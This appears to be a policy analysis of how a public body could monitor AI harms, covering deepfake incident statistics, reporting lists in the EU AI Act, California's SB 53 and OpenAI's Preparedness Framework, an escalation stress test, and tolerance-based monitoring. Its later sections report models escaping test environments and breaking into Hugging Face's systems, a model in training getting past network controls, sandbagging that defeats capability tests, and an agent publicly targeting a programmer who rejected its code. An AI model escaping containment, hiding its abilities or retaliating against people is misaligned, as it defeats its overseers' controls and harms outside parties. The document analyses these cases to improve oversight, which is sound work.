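Nobody has to report deepfakes, and the number made is unknown. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for deepfake use, they counted the stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website where programmers star projects they like to bookmark them. They halved the weight of a star every two years, so 10,000 stars from two years ago count as 5,000.

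A model used this index, Google searches and the trend over time to predict the number of incidents each month. The researchers treated the gap between actual and predicted incidents as a sign of extra risk, then ran an algorithm to find lasting shifts in the average. It found one in March 2022. Extra risk stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months, at about 0.43 standard deviations above the mean. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the change appears to be visible a year earlier in the corrected record.

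This would be very valuable to a monitoring body, but the year's advantage is fragile. Shortening the half-life of the stars to a year or six months put the break in February 2022, while another run with the original half-life put it in September 2021. A more sensitive setting of the algorithm split the record into five periods, and extra risk did not rise above its long-run average until the period that began in January 2023, when the raw counts also surged. There was less than one incident a month throughout 2022, so a few reports could have shifted the date. The algorithm also used the whole record up to 2025. An analyst in March 2022 would have seen only a month or two of slightly high figures and could not have known that they would last.

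Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Their more general finding, that deepfake incidents rose and stayed at a higher level, is better supported because it held under every reasonable change of settings.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. They reflect how many programmers noticed a project, but a person can star a tool without running it, and someone who makes many fakes with it may never star it. The index also omits commercial apps, which need no programming. If criminals moved from free code to a paid service, incidents could rise while the index fell.

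In the five-period analysis, the rules classified deepfakes as "rare and mitigated" even though the database averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month from February to September 2025, the most in any period. The index divides incidents by GitHub stars, which had also multiplied, so the extra risk came out close to average. The paper leaves open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the stars had grown faster than the incidents. A victim of a sexual deepfake would be right to find the label absurd, because the number of fakes in circulation matters to victims regardless of how many GitHub stars there are.

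The main analysis, which used three periods, gave a different label. Under the rules, deepfakes were classed as "endemic and mitigated" from March 2022, but Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because no measure had been shown to reduce the risk lastingly. The change was sensible, but it means the final label came from their judgement.

The paper also examines which policies reduced deepfake harm. The clearest success it reports is a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020, after which risk fell sharply. Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments and companies can still act where they control a platform, but not where anonymous users have their own copies of the software. The argument is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is thin, because the database then had about one deepfake incident every three or four months and the test compared only the three months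 before the change with the three months after.

### Using the records to choose categories

A monitoring body could still use incident records to choose its categories if it did not rank harms by number of entries. One good case is enough to show that a harm is real. The three entries from mid-2026 involving cloned voices of victims' relatives describe the same method in the United States and India, which helps anyone drafting a case definition. Entries may also name the banks, courts or platforms that have better data.

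Incident counts overrepresent harms that make good news stories. A fake video of a prime minister is visual, easy to describe and involves somebody famous, while a benefits system that wrongly rejects one claimant in 50 gives reporters nothing to film. Ongoing harms with no single event to report are even less likely to be counted. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. This is a useful record of media attention, and a monitoring body could use it to look for harms whose coverage had fallen while complaints to banks or charities had not.

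When a category has no recorded incidents, a monitoring body should find out why before acting on that count. Records showed no driverless-car collisions for 46 months because journalists had not noticed them or had not thought them worth a story. For AI-assisted biological attacks, a count of zero probably means that none has occurred. Abraham and colleagues suggest that harms in the first two phases may need only passive scanning, while those that are expanding, or endemic and unmitigated, should be investigated immediately. This would work for fraud, which causes many small losses before it causes large ones, but it would be a mistake for biological attacks, which could remain in the first phase until a disaster occurs. A monitoring body should therefore use phases only to compare harms that produce frequent cases.

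Rising incident counts may reflect rising use, more reporting or more harm per use, and each needs a different response. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to attract more attention. This is a reason to doubt that harm per use is rising, but not proof, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices. For voice fraud, a monitoring body could ask banks for the number of attempted scams as well as successful ones. If attempts doubled while the success rate stayed the same, blocking calls would be a better response than retraining bank staff.

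The total harm still matters when the rate is stable. If driverless cars travelled ten times as far at the same collision rate, they would hit ten times as many people. Exposure figures help explain why a harm is growing, but a monitoring body should not stop monitoring a category because its rate has stopped rising.

### Should experts declare the phase?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot determine a harm's phase. They propose that expert panels should declare the phase after considering the incidents, the corrected figures and what they know of the technology, much as health officials declare the stage of an epidemic. In a summary for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, they describe the framework's purpose as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it".

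Such declarations are clearly in demand. In February 2026, Atherton wrote in the database's roundup that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. The episode also shows how news-based records can contribute to their own growth, since a headline like this encourages reporters to look for more cases, which then enter the database.

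To show how a panel might reason, the researchers read the driverless-car entries without using the state's collision figures. They excluded Tesla because its cars had human supervisors, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so risk would depend mainly on miles driven. They then looked for signs of new deployments and found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's expansion, which became visible in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal from the road in October 2023. They claim that this reading recovered two of the most important shifts in the state's record.

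The researchers' dates only loosely match the five shifts the algorithm found in the state record. The nearest shifts are December 2021, six months before the first incident the researchers attribute to Cruise's expansion, and August 2023, two months before Cruise's suspension. When the same algorithm used only the AI Incident Database, it matched two of the five shifts to the exact month (February 2021 and November 2024). The researchers' reading explained what had happened and who was responsible, which the algorithm cannot do. But as they acknowledge, their reading identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

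More importantly, no independent panel took part. The researchers had the state's figures and knew the industry's history, so they almost certainly knew which dates mattered. Their exercise illustrates how a panel could reason, but it does not show that experts without that knowledge would reach the same answer, or that two panels would agree. In the experiments on Delphi, people's answers converged more than they improved, which gives some reason for caution.

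A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several panels the database entries without the state's collision figures, ask each expert privately to date any changes in risk, and compare the answers with those figures. Experts on driverless cars will remember Cruise's suspension, so the test should include recent months or a less familiar technology with mandatory reports. It also needs one panel that receives no incident entries, as a control. If that panel dated the changes equally well, the experts' general knowledge would be enough, and a monitoring body could convene them without first building a database.

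## The lists that laws and AI developers have adopted, tested on ten incidents

A monitoring body that finds incident records too unreliable could start from a list that others have adopted. The European Union and California have defined the AI incidents that companies must report, and OpenAI publishes the dangers it tests its models for. Copying one of these lists would save time, but each suits its owner's purpose. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through rules drawn partly from such lists and identified four reasons serious harm can go unreported.

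### What the lists contain

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable models, and the code specifies four such risks. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The enacted text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

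OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It divides them into tracked categories, which the company measures against set thresholds, and research categories, which it is still working out how to measure. In May 2026, OpenAI added another list in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. Other developers also have frameworks, and OpenAI says Meta's partly informed its own criteria.

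In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| List | Entries | When an entry applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | After harm, with a partial exception for rights |
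| EU Code of Practice, systemic risks | CBRN; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; loss of control | Before harm |
| California SB 53, critical safety incidents | Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | After harm, except for deception |
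| OpenAI, tracked categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Before harm, when a model passes a threshold |
| OpenAI, research categories | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | No thresholds yet |
| OpenAI, list for regulators | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Before harm, though manipulation has no thresholds yet |

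The lists agree most on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. California covers both through its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

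OpenAI's two frameworks show how much a list depends on its purpose. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list for regulators uses a figure close to California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also includes harmful manipulation, while the *Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other company policies. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A category can therefore be on a list for legal reasons before there is an established way to measure it.

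None of the lists would help much in tracking cloned-voice fraud, so a body that copied any of them would miss most of the harm for which it has good data. The largest single scam mentioned earlier took $25.6 million, about one-fortieth of California's threshold, and California's rule on theft doesn't cover a human criminal who uses a voice tool. In Europe, a $9,000 loss would probably not count as serious harm to property.

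All the lists also omit competitive dynamics and power centralization, two of the five risks that the experts in MIT's survey rated most severe. They also leave out inequality and unemployment, which the experts gave a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even after mitigation. They only partly cover false information, because they address deliberate manipulation but not errors that chatbots spread by accident.

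These gaps make sense for lists that govern individual companies, because no developer can report a race between companies as an incident in its own product. A public monitoring body could track competition, for example by measuring how long developers spend on safety tests before each release.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses its tracked categories. It tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to two familiar harms, and the judgements on cloned-voice fraud are illustrative.

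| Criterion | What it requires | Biological attack | Cloned-voice fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Yes | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, by testing how well software copies voices |
| Severe | The harm could reach OpenAI's threshold | Yes | No |
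| Net new | Existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale or cost, or by that kind of attacker | Yes, if a novice could now do an expert's work | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it | Yes | Yes, for each theft |

The Decoder notes that a capability has to meet all five criteria, so strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another, as it can in a weighted sum. Fraud fails the severity criterion, so it would stay off the list however much evidence there was about its spread.

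OpenAI sets two thresholds in advance for each tracked category. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it helps an expert create a dangerous new threat or completes the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework was under revision in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds in September.

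Research categories don't have thresholds of this kind. OpenAI promises to study how each could cause harm, develop ways to measure it and share summaries of the results where feasible. Some of these categories still affect decisions. If a model appears to be sandbagging, for instance, OpenAI says it will find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities.

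### Should a danger have to be measurable?

Fortune (2025) reports that some safety experts praised OpenAI's new categories for their clearer definitions and attention to emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others had concerns about the changes. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

One objection to requiring measurability is that what scientists can test is not the same as what is dangerous. A poorly understood capability may be the one that most needs attention. Sandbagging is an example, because a model that could hide its abilities would also make the tests for biology and cybersecurity unreliable. Yet sandbagging is a research category, partly because it is hard to test for.

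Nuclear weapons illustrate the same problem. OpenAI moved them to its research categories because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and because of physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. It does not claim that they would do too little damage to qualify. A government institute with security clearance could do tests that OpenAI cannot. Whether a danger can be measured therefore depends partly on who measures it, and a public body should not assume that it cannot measure a danger because a company has placed it in a research category.

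The argument for measurability is that a threshold has no effect if no one can test whether a model has crossed it. Suppose OpenAI promised to delay any model that was too good at undermining safeguards, but had no agreed way to measure that ability. Managers who wanted to release a model could say it was below the threshold, and neither colleagues nor regulators could prove them wrong, so the promise would look reassuring without constraining anyone.

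Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. It makes sense to require a test before tying a category to a binding rule, but it is a mistake to require one before spending any money on the problem. OpenAI's two groups reflect this distinction, but a capability can stay in the research group indefinitely because the company promises periodic reviews without setting deadlines. A monitoring body could give each research category a date by which staff must either propose a measure or explain publicly why they still have none.

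The last criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, may exclude more ongoing harm than the measurability criterion does. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis, so this problem is at least partly measurable. But a harm fails the last criterion if it builds up slowly and better design or treatment could reduce it.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

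Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, wanted to know whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch serious ones in practice. They first built their own framework by collecting 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as finance, nuclear safety and public health, then reducing them to eight. An assessor works through the eight in order.

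| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor? |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a CBRN weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? |
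| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. A discarded incident can therefore still be serious for one country. Any event in criterion 3 leads straight to escalation, and so does severe harm that spreads across borders.

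The researchers chose ten incidents that covered the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, along with some newer problems. For each one, they asked whether the framework would have triggered a response, at which step and on what evidence. They then varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected or the data a developer could supply, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | What happened | Result |
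|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexual deepfakes | Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including children | Escalate |
| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
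| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles and media made with AI | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI systems to learn from | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Security researchers took under three minutes to get into a database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Hostile coding agent | An AI agent researched and publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
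| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities disrupted a suspected poison attack in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israeli forces reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user's violent conversations before he carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best on incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI. The cyber-espionage case, for example, led to immediate escalation. The exposed database had caused only moderate harm, but it met criterion 8 because an attacker could have caused far more harm with the 1.5 million access tokens inside.

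The ricin case points to a weakness in the order of the steps. Assessors consider causation first, so they can discard an event in which AI's role is uncertain before asking whether it was a near miss. This works poorly for biological and chemical attacks, where investigators may need months to establish what a suspect learned from a chatbot. Health officials would not discard an outbreak because its cause was uncertain, since the international rules cover events of unknown cause. A monitoring body could put unconfirmed biological and chemical cases on hold and reopen them when the investigation ends.

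The framework also has no separate criterion for novelty, whereas one of the four questions in the international health rules is whether an event is unusual or unexpected. Gomez and colleagues considered including novelty but left it out because novelty alone did not justify escalation. Leaving it out is reasonable for deciding whether to contact other governments, but a body that also looks for new kinds of harm should record it.

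The paper reports that two of the five escalated incidents, the sexual deepfakes and the psychological harm, passed the severity test only after the researchers grouped many small harms together, and that neither reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's written descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining those scores. An assessor who followed the descriptions strictly would have escalated only three of the ten incidents.

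The scale may also underrate harm to vulnerable people. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to someone testing the chatbot out of curiosity. Gomez and colleagues suggest adjusting severity ratings based on who is affected. They point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental-health risk, but don't use this information to rate incidents.

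### Waiting for confirmed harm

From the test and a reading of the laws, the researchers identified four causes of missed incidents. The simplest is that a law may not require a report until somebody has been hurt. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, California's reporting duty would begin only after the theft had led to death or injury. (Gomez and colleagues say property damage is enough, but that wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections.) The developer would then have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, but the developer might never learn that a later attack had used its model.

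This gap showed in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This is probably because the enacted text counts a cyberattack only if it causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The clause on deception requires no injury, but it applies only if the model deceived its own developer, and not if the test was designed to provoke that behaviour.

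OpenAI afterwards asked California to require monitoring for such events during training and testing. Its proposal covered conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, even if the conduct caused no measurable damage.

An always-notify trigger closes this kind of gap. Criterion 3 works like the short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report after a single case. Gomez and colleagues would use such triggers when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. Usually the developer sees the dangerous request or the theft, while police and hospitals see any harm. The developer has the least incentive to report, which is a reason to make reports mandatory.

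The requirement that harm be likely is too strict for biological weapons. Most people who obtain dangerous information will never carry out an attack. But if one in 10,000 reports of someone obtaining it preceded an attack that cost $500 billion, the expected harm per report would be $50 million, enough to justify an analyst's time.

The trigger does have to be narrow. If half a million users are 0.07% of the weekly total, the rate OpenAI reported, then the total is about 700 million. A filter for CBRN assistance that wrongly flagged one in a million of them would generate 700 false reports a week. At ten minutes each, checking these would take about 117 hours, or three analysts working full time. A monitoring body should therefore have the developer review flagged conversations first, and require notification only where the model gave substantial help. OpenAI's "High" threshold, which compares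 a model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, would be a reasonable starting point for defining "substantial help".

### Judging incidents one at a time

Many small harms can add up to a serious one without any of them meeting a reporting threshold. At the peak of the Grok episode, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but that the millions together rate 4 or 5. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. The 10,000 cloned-voice calls in the earlier example, which take $90 million in total, would therefore fall short even if the threshold were $50 million.

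Grouping also helps establish causation. It is often impossible to tell whether one person would have become ill without a chatbot, just as doctors can rarely prove that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. A pattern across thousands of users is better evidence, although those users must still be compared with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European banks and insurers already have to combine computer failures that share a root cause. For AI, Gomez and colleagues distinguish between technical causes (such as one software fault), shared capabilities (such as voice cloning) and shared context, with different time limits for each. These rules have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise an advocate could choose a cause as broad as "synthetic media" and a period of five years, and almost any harm would pass the threshold.

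Grouping cases works only if someone can see all of them. Developers would have to pool data to find a criminal who moves from one chatbot to another. Even pooled data would not have revealed the Russian influence campaigns, which came to light through intelligence agencies, journalists and independent audits of media. A monitoring body that relied entirely on developers' logs would miss operations whose pattern is visible only outside those logs.

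### Thresholds that nobody can test

Some legal definitions are too vague to apply. The EU requires developers to report breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could comply reliably, somebody would have to list the duties, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in the developer's data. A testable rule for an agency that uses AI to decide benefit claims might require a report if the system wrongly rejected one group at more than 1.5 times the rate of another in any three-month period. If it wrongly rejected 2% of claims from one group and 4% from another, the agency would have to report.

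California's thresholds are easier to apply than the EU's. Most people could agree on whether more than 50 people had died, but few incidents will kill that many. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, but neither mass injuries nor $1 billion in damage. They treat this gap and the EU's vagueness as one problem, but the EU needs clearer measures, while California would need lower thresholds if it wanted to learn about ordinary harm.

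DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption lasting over 24 hours, two or more EU countries involved, and losses above €100,000. An AI monitoring body could set similar thresholds for fraud, since banks record losses and customers. Thresholds like these would be much less useful for damage to trust or dignity, which nobody records in such units.

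The ten incidents also allow a rough check of SB 53. As the paper describes them, none clearly meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Several caused no reported deaths, and where people did die, the model had not clearly done any of the things the definition requires. The law is meant to catch catastrophes, so this does not mean it has failed, but a monitoring body could wait a long time for its first report and learn little about AI harm in the meantime.

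### Standing conditions and tolerance-based monitoring

The last cause is the hardest to fix. Emotional dependence on chatbots, gradual manipulation and the erosion of reliable information are ongoing conditions, with no single event to report. Anthropic tried to measure one such harm in 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. It found severe "disempowerment potential", a risk of undermining people's own judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

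Rules designed for events work badly for an ongoing harm such as psychological harm among ChatGPT's users. Those users live all over the world, so the harm always meets the test for crossing borders. If meeting that test triggers escalation, the alerts never stop and people learn to ignore them. If it doesn't, the harm is never reported. The "escalate" result in the stress test doesn't resolve this problem, because an assessor would reach the same result every week.

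Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a body measures a harm continuously and responds when it changes abnormally. Financial firms monitor fraud this way. They expect some losses every month and investigate when losses exceed an agreed level. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

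Suppose a chatbot company with 700 million weekly users reports the share who show signs of a mental-health crisis. The usual figure is 0.070%, or 490,000 people, and it normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.004 percentage points. The monitoring body agrees on three tolerances:

- a spike, meaning any week above 0.082% (three standard deviations above the baseline)
- a sustained rise, meaning four weeks in a row above 0.074% (one standard deviation above it)
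- a ceiling, meaning any week above 0.100%, whatever the recent trend

| Week | Share of users | Weeks in a row above 0.074% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071% | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.069% | 0 | None |
| 3 | 0.075% | 1 | None |
| 4 | 0.076% | 2 | None |
| 5 | 0.075% | 3 | None |
| 6 | 0.077% | 4 | Investigate |

No single week looks alarming, but the run of high figures triggers an investigation in week 6, when about 49,000 more people than usual show signs of a crisis. The body would then ask whether the company had released a new model, changed its filter or attracted different users. If the weekly figures varied independently and followed a normal distribution, the spike rule would cause a false alarm in about 7% of years and the rule on sustained rises in about 3%. Together, the two rules would cause roughly one false alarm a decade, which a small team could easily handle.

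The baseline matters as much as the tolerances, because resetting it too often can hide a slow rise. Suppose the share rises by 2% of its value every month and the company resets the baseline each time. The monthly increase is too small to trigger either of the first two rules, yet after two years the share has reached 0.113%, an increase of 61%. The share would cross the fixed ceiling in month 19. A body should therefore keep one tolerance fixed.

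A tolerance can also make existing harm seem acceptable, because the alarm goes off only when the number of people affected grows. A body that thinks 490,000 people in distress is already too many could set the ceiling below the current level, so that the company would be in breach from the first day and have to present a plan for reducing the harm. The body should not assume that the chatbot caused every case, since some users would have been unwell anyway.

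Gomez and colleagues describe three steps towards such a system: developers and monitoring bodies agree on what to measure, collect the figures continuously, and then set the tolerances. They have not yet agreed on what to measure. OpenAI counts users in a week and Anthropic counts conversations, and their categories only partly overlap, so nobody can tell from the published figures which company's chatbot is safer. Without common definitions, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline, and a company could reduce its reported harm by making its filter less sensitive. Both companies' figures are also snapshots rather than continuous measurements.

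This sequence applies to the other causes too. The researchers say that triggers depend on definitions, which in turn depend on data. If California added manipulation to its list of critical safety incidents, reports would be unreliable until developers knew what counted as manipulation and had the records to detect it. A monitoring body with six analysts therefore has reason to plan for about a year of work on definitions before expecting useful alarms about any standing condition.

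### How much ten incidents can show

The stress test is small, and the people who ran it also designed the framework. They picked the incidents, applied the criteria and judged whether the results were right. They acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements. Two of the ten cases, the influence campaigns and the poisoned training data, overlap because both draw partly on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. None of the ten involves ordinary fraud, biased decisions or driverless cars, so the results are weak evidence about the harms a body would meet most often.

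The study also gives no false-alarm rate. To estimate one, the researchers would have needed minor incidents that a good framework should discard. A useless rule that escalated every incident would also have caught the five they escalated. Those five escalations therefore don't measure how well the framework performs, or how well the laws do, which the researchers analysed by reading the texts.

The evidence for the four causes is stronger than the evidence for the individual incident results, because readers can check most of the causes against the law. They can confirm, for example, that SB 53 makes a theft of model weights reportable only if it results in death or injury. Ten selected cases cannot show how often these gaps hide serious harm.

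A stronger test would use about 100 incidents, most drawn at random from a database and some chosen for their severity. Two assessors who had no part in the design would judge each incident independently, using only the information available in its first week. A different panel would later decide which incidents had deserved a response. At an hour per judgement, the assessors would need about 200 hours in total. A monitoring body could run this test on its own draft rules before adopting them, to learn how many serious incidents the rules missed and how many trivial ones its analysts would have to read.

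## How lists are revised as capabilities change

Even a list that passes such a test can go out of date within months, as developers release models with abilities that nobody anticipated when writing it. Between April 2025 and September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped one danger from its main framework, put a version of it on a different list, and moved another up to its highest level.

### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

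OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other measures that would address the risk instead, including limits on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

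OpenAI did not explain in that announcement which of its five criteria for tracked categories were not met by persuasion. The most likely are the requirements that a danger be measurable and that its harm be immediate or irreversible, since opinions shift gradually and people sometimes change their minds back. A clearer reason is the preference for monitoring after release that OpenAI expressed a year later. This preference has some merit because laboratory tests leave out much of what determines a real campaign's effect. A test can show that a chatbot changes the minds of 100 volunteers who have agreed to talk to it, but a campaign's effect also depends on how many accounts the operators control, how quickly platforms remove them and whether anyone reads the posts.

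But removing the persuasion category left OpenAI relying on investigations, which can begin only after somebody has misused a model, whereas a threshold commits a company to act before release. OpenAI's investigators also see mainly what happens on OpenAI's own products, so they could lose track of a campaign that moved to a competitor's model. And without a regular test, the company has no record of whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. It could have kept testing for persuasion without letting the results decide releases.

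Persuasion returned in another form in May 2026, when OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" on its list for regulators. The EU's Code of Practice covers manipulation, so the law probably explains the change better than any new finding about what models can do.

The new category is also narrower than persuasion in the ordinary sense. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A chatbot could persuade one user to give away his savings without being part of such a campaign. OpenAI's old persuasion ratings and any future manipulation ratings would therefore cover different things. Outsiders can easily lose track of such changes. In August 2026, almost 16 months after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over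 potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed persuasion among the framework's risk areas.

### Cybersecurity rises from High to Critical

OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list throughout this period and changed only the rating. A High rating means a model could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical rating means it could create new ones.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it tested an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Its staff had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued testing.

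On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI conceded that limiting Astra's abilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own weaknesses.

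The provisional rating was useful because it let OpenAI act 25 days before it had confirmation. The company treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or techniques may reveal more ability later. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. A monitoring body could adopt the same rule for severe dangers and label such ratings "suspected", as health agencies do with cases of disease. It would then have to set a date for confirming or withdrawing each one, or unconfirmed ratings would accumulate on its list.

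### The Hugging Face breach and the promised rewrite

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

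Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time, so an alert set at the Critical level would not have triggered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company later tested the safeguards it uses on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If that is right, the danger came as much from the test conditions as from the model's ability, and a list of capabilities alone could not have captured it.

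On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching levels its writers had only imagined. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI told reporters that the breach was not the only reason for the changes. Because the two causes came three weeks apart, outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough to prompt the rewrite.

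| Date in 2026 | What prompted the change | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Tests of Astra | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls |
| 18 August | The breach and the tests of Astra | Announced the rewrite and described new monitoring for its most capable models |
| 1 September | Further tests of Astra | Rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity |
| 20 September | A model in training got past network controls | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |
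| 28 September | Experience up to that point | Published guidelines for safety documents during training |

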